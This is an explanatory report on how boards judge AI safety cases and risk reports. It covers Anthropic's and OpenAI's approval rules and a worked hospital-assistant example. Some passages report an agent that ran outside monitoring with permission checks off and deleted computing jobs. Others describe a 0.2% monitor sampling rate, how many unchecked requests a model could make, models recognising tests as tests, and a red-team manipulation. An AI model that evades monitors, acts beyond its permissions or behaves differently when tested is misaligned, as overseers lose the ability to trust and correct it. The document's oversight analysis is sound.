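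Anthropic was most open about its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, calls the accounts of incidents useful and the risk labels the least interesting content. In one incident, an employee's agents ran outside monitoring with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic also claimed that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", partly because it expects to detect bad behaviour. A board should be shown the incident alongside that claim.

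The monitoring figures belong there too. The monitor checked only 0.2% of the activity in one category of internal traffic in which models use tools. If it picks requests at random, a model could make about 350 before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked at least one. According to the commentary, all the incidents that led to the higher misalignment rating happened in this category.

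Another disclosure is that the classifier guards in the February table, the filters that block help with biological weapons, were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from the contractors who rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges without them. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this correction as part of the most serious matter in the document.

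Readers have to be able to trace each safeguard in the summary to evidence that it is switched on, such as the pensions company's record of 3 March, when IT staff tried to release a payment and failed. That evidence has to cover every group of users. In February, a reader could have traced "classifier guards" from the summary to a section describing how the guards work, but that description isn't evidence that they were switched on.

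Redactions in the public version prevent readers from tracing some claims to their support. Anthropic lists ten measures against theft of its models and has removed its caveats about six of them without saying which six. It has a fair reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, and its board can read the full text. But a customer can't tell which of the ten measures to trust less, and should list that under "what is unknown" on the first page of its own case.

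## Independent challenge, understanding and approval

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, an aerospace company, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

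*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains why the actual safety case did neither. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

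That last failure is the most useful for a board to remember, because on paper the Nimrod safety case had independent review. A board should ask its own reviewers what they read, what they objected to and what changed as a result.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described how safety cases in general had become "paper safety", too long and with too little input from the people who operate the equipment. His review had proposed renaming them "risk cases" to focus authors on danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

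### Whether writing a safety case distorts the writer's judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects safety cases to do similar damage at AI companies. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that people writing a safety case must look for reasons a model is safe, which is bad for their reasoning. He also thinks a company unable to make a good case would very probably go ahead anyway, which would pressure its staff to make the case look good. He would rather see a risk report, which would collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, but wouldn't have to reach a verdict.

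The main counterargument is that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, it may be impossible to show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, and whether this seems like a reason to stop or to carry on depends on which of the two has to be proved. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would stop them.

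In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of expert opinion, Joshua Clymer says that leading the 2024 paper *Safety Cases* improved his thinking by drawing his attention to faults too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. He still prefers risk reports as a near-term policy because they take less work and are more likely to win political support.

Feakins and colleagues reply that established safety engineers already do what Greenblatt wants, because they collect evidence about risk throughout development. They argue that his complaint applies only to safety cases that people write at the end to confirm a decision. They are right about what a safety case should be, but the Nimrod case came from an industry that already had the proper methods, so good methods are not enough.

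A serious search for defeaters partly answers the objection, provided someone has a reason to find them. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions to ask when a case seems too neat. Have the authors left out awkward facts? Do they admit doubts in the details and then ignore them in the conclusion? Does the argument hold together only because they drew the system's boundary too tightly? For example, the pensions case would look much stronger if it treated changes of telephone number as another department's responsibility.

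Greenblatt's alternative is better suited to informing the public than to getting a decision. A board has to approve or refuse, and a report without a verdict leaves the directors to construct the argument themselves. He accepts that a developer could include a safety case in a risk report and let others criticise it there, which would suit a board well. Directors can check whether the search for defeaters was serious by asking the authors to name a claim, limit or safeguard that changed because of it. If the authors can't name one, the search probably wasn't serious.

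### Showing that the decision maker understands

A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its authors understood the system, since it was hard to write one without that understanding. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is no longer true, because AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody involved really understands. They propose that the decision maker write a separate statement in which they claim to understand enough to make this particular decision and give evidence for that claim.

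The decision maker has to grasp four things:

- the system and its surroundings, which for the pensions company include the clerks, the letters and the payment software;
- the safety argument and the evidence for it;
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
- the framing, or why the board is taking this decision instead of another.

A director could master the first three and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat the framing as a precondition for the others.

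For each of the four, the decision maker shows understanding through five abilities. The questions below adapt the researchers' tests to the pensions trial.

| Ability | What the director does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Traces how the claim follows from the evidence | Why would the trial lose less than £830,000 even if every draft were wrong? |
| Explain | Gives the argument in plain words, without notes | What would you tell a pensioner who asked why an AI system read her letter? |
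| Predict | Says what a change would do to the case | IT lets the agent release small payments. Which of our reasons for approval no longer hold? |
| Challenge | Finds flaws that others have missed | We have put a serious error into this summary. Where is it? |
| Revise | Says how the case or the decision would have to change | Investigators changed a telephone number at the first attempt. What would you approve now? |

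A question about prediction works best if an expert writes it in advance, keeps it secret and records the director's answer before revealing the expected one. It also helps to imagine that the decision has proved unsafe after six months, and to say what the board misjudged.

No director can reconstruct every part of a technical case. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish direct grasp, where the decision maker can personally explain and defend a part of the case, from warranted deference, where the decision maker relies on someone else's understanding and says why that person deserves trust. A director could reasonably defer to the fraud investigators, for example, because they have no stake in the launch and showed the director the letter that got past the clerk. "The technical team is happy" is not a warrant, because it gives no reason to trust the team. The director also has to know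 what role the investigators' finding plays in the argument and what would follow if they were wrong.

Deference can form a chain, in which a chief executive may rely on a head of technology, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the engineers and the two heads each pass on nine out of ten important doubts, the chief executive hears about 73% of them. The researchers leave open how anyone could justify trust along such a chain. As a partial remedy, the board could question an engineer directly.

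The decision maker's written statement also lists what they do not fully understand. For each item, it states how much they understand and whether the decision depends on that item.

| Item | Director's grasp | Does the trial depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent reads handwriting | None | No, only on how its drafts are handled | Record it and move on |
| Why the agent's account cannot release payments | Its role only | Yes | Rely on the head of IT, and write down why |
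| How the £1,000 limit caps the loss | Partial | Yes | Go through the sum again before voting |

The register covers what one person understands, so it differs from a list of residual doubts. At the pensions company, whether a criminal can change a telephone number is a residual doubt, because nobody there knows the answer and explaining more to the director wouldn't settle it. The director isn't ready to decide if the decision depends on something they don't understand and can't rely on someone else to understand.

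Decision makers also record any unease they can't yet explain, then look for its cause. If the investigation doesn't resolve the unease, they add it to the case as a defeater.

### The trial on an invented robotics company

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the staff of the fictional robotics company, whose chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The company required that the risk of injury to people working beside its robots be very low and that losses from faulty code stay below $10 million.

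The team first planned to deploy Gemini for general use. Google DeepMind's published case could not support this, because it depended on Google's own oversight and concerned far larger harms. The team narrowed the plan to an agent for product developers and added checks on its code and physical safeguards on the robots. Even then, it had no evidence that the new controls would work, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the controls.

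This is the trial's most persuasive result, because the attempt to show understanding led to a different and safer proposal. The team also compared its case with official guidance on human insiders who turn against their employers, and found that the case left out the possibility of the agent influencing employees or helping a malicious one.

The personal statements exposed further gaps, even though the people writing them had worked on the case. The top-level claim set a limit of 1 in 10,000, and one participant wrote in their register that they had no idea where the figure came from, although the decision depended on it. Another felt uneasy because the argument for oversight seemed so complete. This participant observed that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

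The trial shows that people can apply the method, but gives little evidence about whether it improves decisions. The company was imaginary, and members of the research team played its decision makers. The team wrote most of the tests of understanding but did not take them, and nobody tried them on real decision makers. A busy director may well refuse to take ten tests, or may learn to pass them without understanding much. In a smaller version, the chair could put three unseen questions to three different directors before the vote. That would take perhaps 20 minutes, and a wrong answer would at least show the board where it needed help.

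### A signed statement of judgement

The method ends with what Barrett and colleagues call a "sentencing statement", in which the decision maker gives a judgement on the case and the reasons for it. The verdict on the decision maker's own understanding can be "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient". It makes sense to add a signature and a date, so that nobody can later be unsure who made the judgement or what they knew. For the pensions trial, it might read:

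> I approve a trial from 1 to 30 June with twenty clerks, on pensions below £1,000 a month. I accept that it will lose less than £830,000, and I can explain why. I rely on the head of IT's claim that the agent cannot release payments. She showed me the record of the failed attempt on 3 March and will repeat the test on the first morning. I do not know how the agent reads handwriting, but this decision does not depend on it. Nobody yet knows whether a criminal could change a telephone number first. I accept that doubt for the trial because the limit on pensions caps the loss. I understand enough to approve this trial, but not to approve use by all 200 clerks.

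The last sentence makes it harder for anyone to treat approval of the trial as approval of everything that might come after it.

### Who approves and who can object

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets out how the company approves its Risk Reports. Staff experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

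The board and the trust therefore normally hear about the decision after it is made. But if Anthropic's reasons for going ahead depend heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, both bodies have to approve the report explicitly. The extra check is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that their rivals are doing the same thing.

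Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress) and the public version leaves out so much that an outside expert couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the board first sees the report, when the company may have already carried out the decision they are commenting on. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

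Employees have some power to object. At least 200 of them see the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients. Once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right, so the firm could pass a safety case like the Nimrod's.

The rules can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The April changes gave the trust its power to request reviews, and the July version reduced the number of staff entitled to see everything. Changes need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole arrangement depends on trusting the company, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

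OpenAI divides these powers differently. Its Safety Advisory Group gives advice before management decides but cannot block the decision. The board can reverse the decision, though it may learn of it late. A company writing its own rules should specify separately who decides, who can veto and who has a right to be heard, and it should hear from the last group before deciding.

Some reviewers are less independent than they look. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a short section in which the company's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment of misalignment. A model may well spot errors that people missed, but its approval shouldn't count as a second opinion on whether models like it are safe.

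The people who will use the system can often see problems that experts can't. Offshore oil and gas operators write safety cases of 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers concerned will read one, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*. The pensions company should give the twenty clerks the ten-page argument and ask them what is wrong with it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

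In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, but researchers cited in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* said these organisations got less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said each organisation had a narrow remit, only two seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

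Apollo Research, one of the four, said the assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

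The access is still valuable because assessors who can examine internal models and training processes can check many claims that outsiders would have to take on faith. But the restrictions matter most for problems that nobody has written down. An engineer who suspects a test was badly run may not be on the approved list, and will hesitate to speak if the employer has to know first. OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack.

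Greenblatt's ideal goes further than OpenAI's programme, because an independent team would have an employee's access and write the risk report itself. He admits that staff may share less with one another if they expect an outsider to publish what they say. He also isn't sure that outsiders would do much better than a strong internal safety team. One advantage of using outsiders is that the public can more easily criticise a company for shutting out a named organisation than for choosing a compliant team of its own.

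A board reading an assessor's report should look for a paragraph that lists which people the assessors asked to meet, which documents they requested, and which requests the company refused.

### What laws and public commitments add

Regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on voluntary policies such as Anthropic's, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These rules apply mainly to developers of the most capable models.

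| Rule | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | A safety framework, and a report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model that explains why its risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, prompt reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers |
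| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety protocols, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord (September 2026), voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the December deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors before they know the standards.

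These rules will give buyers more documentation, but a buyer's directors are still responsible. British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. After Barings bank collapsed in 1995, a court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it, and must know enough about the business to do so. This standard is close to warranted deference.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused an outbreak of listeria that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A record of the questions directors asked about an AI system would help to show such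 an effort, while a signature on a document nobody read would suggest they had made none.

### Approving with conditions

If the evidence supports only some uses of a system, the board can approve those uses for a limited time. The approval should fit on one page.

| Condition | Pensions trial |
|---|---|
| Scope | Twenty clerks, pensions below £1,000 a month, drafts only, one named version |
| Expiry | 30 June, when the agent stops unless the board has voted again |
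| Owner | The head of payments, by name, with a named deputy |
| Dissent | The fraud manager would wait three weeks for the test on telephone numbers; the board's reply is attached |
| Power to stop | Any of the twenty clerks, the owner or the duty manager; only the board can extend the trial |

The expiry date should end the approval automatically. If the agent keeps running until someone objects, a busy board can extend the trial by forgetting about it. Changes to the agent can also end an approval early, as the triggers for withdrawal do. The robotics team's claim lasted three months. Whenever anyone changed the agent's model, supporting software or permissions during that time, it could not add code to products until staff had checked the new arrangement.

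The owner should be one person rather than a committee, so that a specific person can be reached outside working hours. That person needs the authority and budget to meet the conditions, and preferably should not have a bonus that depends on the trial's success.

People who disagree should write down their objection in their own words before the vote, along with the evidence that would change their minds. The fraud manager has a good point, since three weeks is a short delay. The board might answer that the limit on pensions caps the loss, and that the investigators can do their test during the trial. Recording both views lets the board check at renewal which one held up, and gives the next person with a doubt a reason to raise it.

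Stopping the agent should be easier than starting it again. If a clerk stops it by mistake, the company loses perhaps a day while people draft changes by hand, but pensioners may lose money if a clerk hesitates over a real fault. The company should thank clerks for false alarms, because those who have seen a colleague get into trouble for one will wait until they are certain.

The main danger of conditional approval is that renewal becomes a habit. After three months without incident, the agent will start to seem "safe anyway", although an incident-free trial of this size provides very little evidence about its accuracy. Each renewal should therefore depend on answering a question that the last approval left open. If nobody has tried to change a pensioner's telephone number by 30 June, the board should let the approval lapse.

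## A worked example of a hospital's deployment decision

The hospital group and figures in this example are fictional. The group's patients send 100,000 messages a month about medicines, asking, for instance, whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood pressure tablet. The group wants an AI assistant to reply without a nurse reading the answer first.

A dangerous answer is one that could seriously harm a patient who followed it. The board will accept an average of at most five dangerous answers a month that the monitor fails to stop and that reach patients. It checks this limit using the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results.

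The setting in this example resembles real ones. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT with the company K Health in March 2026. According to Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026), it answers patients' questions using their medical records and can identify possible medication interactions. The volume in the example is realistic for a large group, since Kaiser Permanente analysed 4.7 million patient messages on all subjects from five months of 2023, or about 940,000 a month.

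However, most of the evidence does not support letting the AI answer without human review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them.

### From 3,000 clean tests to a monthly figure

The hospital gave the assistant 3,000 of last year's messages with the names removed, and pharmacists found no dangerous answers. By the 3/n rule, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is at most 0.1%, or 100 in 100,000 messages.

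This clean run is probably the least realistic part of the example. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Even at 2.9%, the hospital would have seen about 87 such errors. Those cases were clinical consultations, which are probably harder than everyday questions about medicines, and the models are now at least a year old. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), from the developer Hippocratic AI, is more encouraging. It reports that advice risking severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00% as the company improved its system.

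Real pilots can also be much smaller. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Hartford's pilot covered 400 conversations and revealed no apparent safety issues. K Health's founder thought PatientGPT had passed the test, but AI researchers doubted that 400 cases were enough. The arithmetic supports their doubt, because after 400 clean conversations the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 750 dangerous answers in 100,000.

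None of the hospital's 3,000 tests concerned a child, although a fifth of live messages do, so the 0.1% bound doesn't cover those 20,000 messages. Children's doses depend on weight and age, and *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* found that all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines. The hospital leaves these messages to its nurses, which reduces the assistant's share to 80,000. PatientGPT is also only for patients aged 18 and over, according to a statement in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Parents can ask about their children from their own accounts, so an age limit on accounts isn't enough. The hospital has to check that its filter catches those messages too.

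The supplier then runs a probe on the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model recognised 600 of the tests as tests. Some of these may be false alarms, but the hospital drops all 600 to be cautious. That leaves 2,400 tests and raises the bound to 0.125%.

| Evidence counted | Clean tests | Upper bound on the error rate | Messages a month | Dangerous answers a month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
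| All tests, treating children's messages as equally safe | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Adults' messages only | 3,000 | 0.1% | 80,000 | 80 |
| Adults' messages, without the recognised tests | 2,400 | 0.125% | 80,000 | 100 |

Before dropping the 600 tests, the hospital should check what they have in common. If most were about overdoses, the remaining 2,400 would include too few about overdoses to represent live messages. In this example, the 600 covered a mix of topics.

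A red team had also found two serious weaknesses. The assistant accepted patients' false claims that a doctor had approved a double dose, and in long conversations it failed to take into account allergies that patients had mentioned at the start. The supplier fixed both, and the hospital reran all its tests on the fixed version, including its tests of the monitor. All the figures here come from the rerun.

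The red-team failure rate doesn't belong in the calculation. Palmer reports that red-teamers found an 8.5% failure rate for PatientGPT in high-risk scenarios, but Hartford's study didn't specify the scenarios. Nobody can tell from that figure how often PatientGPT would fail on ordinary messages.

### How many get past the monitor

The hospital's monitor is a second model that compares each answer with the patient's record and holds suspicious ones for a pharmacist. Hospital staff planted dangerous errors in 200 good answers, and the monitor caught 180 of them, or 90%. If the assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a month, 10 will reach patients, twice the board's limit.

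The monitor's 90% catch rate is an estimate based on 20 misses in 200 cases. The true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound), in which case 14 dangerous answers would get through instead of 10.

The bigger worry is that the monitor may share the assistant's blind spots, and testing it with errors planted by people might not reveal them. If the monitor catches only half of the assistant's real errors, 50 a month will reach patients.

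Published results make this worry realistic. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a test of 34 models on medical questions. More than half of the models made high-risk errors on each of the 15 riskiest questions, and all 34 got the worst question wrong. These results are a good reason not to rely on 90%, though they don't show that 50% is the right figure, because the models were answering questions rather than checking answers. Giving the models clean evidence cut the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, which suggests that the hospital should give its monitor the official guidance on each drug.

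The hospital could also add a checker that follows fixed rules, such as a maximum dose for each drug. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with a hospital record system. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that could see the full patient record caught 97% of the errors. The hospital can use the same approach but can't assume the same catch rate, because the agents in the study were looking up results and ordering drugs and tests, not writing to patients.

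Ghafouri's results also show that a monitor raises fewer false alarms when it sees more of the agent's work. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged 6% to 8%. Even at 6%, the hospital's monitor would hold 4,800 good answers a month out of 80,000. At five minutes each, checking them would take 400 hours, the work of nearly three full-time pharmacists.

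### The choices

The number of dangerous answers that reach patients each month is at most

messages × (3/n) × share the monitor misses

where n is the number of clean tests that the model didn't recognise. To keep this at five or below, the hospital needs

n = 3 × messages × share missed / 5

| Option | Reaching patients a month if the monitor catches 90% | If it catches 50% | Clean, unrecognised tests needed at 90% | At 50% |
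|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch, 80,000 messages | 10 | 50 | 4,800 | 24,000 |
| Pilot, 8,000 messages | 1 | 5 | 480 | 2,400 |

With 2,400 tests, the full launch fails under either assumption. The pilot meets the limit under both, but with nothing to spare at 50%.

The board could delay until the hospital has run enough tests for a full launch. If the model keeps recognising a fifth of them as tests, the hospital must run 30,000 in total to get 24,000 usable ones, which is 27,000 more than it has run so far. Checking those answers at five minutes each would take 2,250 hours.

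An assistant that is safe enough could still fail the tests. Suppose its true rate is one dangerous answer in 10,000. A full launch would then produce eight dangerous answers a month. If the monitor caught half, four would reach patients, which is within the limit. But this assistant would have only about a 9% chance of completing 24,000 tests without a dangerous answer. A better monitor would help more than a long delay, because catching 90% of dangerous answers instead of 50% would cut the number of tests needed by four-fifths.

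The pilot's weakness is that it meets the board's limit by involving fewer people. At 50% recall, up to one answer in 1,600 could be dangerous and reach a patient, whether the assistant answers 8,000 messages or 80,000. The limit protects the hospital's patients as a group but doesn't make the assistant safer for the person using it. The hospital should tell patients in the pilot that an AI system is answering and let them choose a nurse instead.

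In return, the pilot can produce the evidence that the full launch lacks. Clinicians watched every conversation in Hartford's pilot. If the hospital's pharmacists read all 8,000 answers a month, at two minutes each, the work would take about 267 hours a month. After three months they would have read 24,000 answers to real messages, the number needed for a full launch if the monitor catches 50% of dangerous answers. None of the 24,000 could be dangerous, including any that the monitor stopped. If one were, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be about 0.02%, and a full launch would meet the limit only if the monitor caught about 70% of them.

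A more cautious board could choose a different product. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's assistant helps patients write clearer messages to their care team and gives no medical advice, according to TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it*. That avoids most of the danger, but staff still have to answer every message.

The fictional board chooses the pilot.

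### The one-page summary

| Part | Summary for the board |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve a three-month pilot in which the assistant answers 8,000 adults' messages about medicines a month. The alternatives are a launch to all 80,000, a delay for more tests, or no assistant. |
| Claim | We are 95% confident that, on average, no more than 5 dangerous answers a month will reach patients. This assumes that live messages resemble our tests and that the monitor catches at least half of dangerous answers. |
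| Reasons for | The assistant gave no dangerous answers in 2,400 tests that it showed no sign of recognising. The monitor caught 180 of 200 planted errors. |
| Reasons against | If the monitor catches only half, the pilot has no margin. Each patient faces the same risk per answer as in a full launch. The red team found two serious weaknesses, now fixed, and may have missed others. |
| Unknown | Whether patients will ask the assistant harder questions than they ask nurses. How often nurses' own answers are dangerous. |
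| Conditions | We choose patients at random, and they can opt out. Nurses answer messages about children. Pharmacists check answers that the monitor holds before they go out, and read all the others within a day. |
| Triggers | The chief pharmacist suspends the assistant if two dangerous answers reach patients in a month, if it answers more than ten messages about children in a month, or if the supplier changes the model. |
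| Expiry | The pilot ends after three months unless the board votes again. |

The hospital chose two dangerous answers in a month as the trigger because that threshold separates a good assistant from a bad one fairly well. If the true average is five a month, at least two will reach patients in about 96% of months. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and half of those are caught, the average is 0.4, and at least two will reach patients in only about 6% of months. The hospital should still investigate if even one reaches a patient.

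### If live messages are harder than the tests

The calculation depends most on the tests resembling live messages, which is why the hospital tested with real messages. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of 15,555 real health conversations, points out that tests with invented patients can't show how often real questions go wrong. But last year's patients were writing to nurses and expected to wait for a reply. People who know that a machine will answer at any hour may ask it about chest pain. In Hartford's early testing, patients asked PatientGPT about their own symptoms about a third of the time.

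Suppose a tenth of the pilot's messages, or 800 a month, turn out to be urgent questions of a kind the tests didn't include. Suppose also that the assistant gives dangerous answers to 1.4% of them, which is less than half the lowest error rate in *First, do NOHARM*. Those 800 messages would add about 11 dangerous answers to the 9 that the bound allows for the other 7,200. The total would be 20 instead of 10, and with half of them caught, 10 a month would reach patients.

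The pilot would then exceed the board's limit, even though neither the assistant nor the monitor had changed. The trigger would probably suspend the pilot within about ten days, but by then at least two patients would have received dangerous advice.

If the board thinks this is likely, it could halve the pilot to 4,000 messages a month, but the pharmacists would then need six months to read 24,000 answers. A better choice is to have them read each answer before it goes out. This takes the same number of hours and still measures the assistant's error rate on real messages. Patients would no longer get instant replies, so the hospital wouldn't learn how they behave when they do. It would have to test that separately before letting the assistant answer alone.
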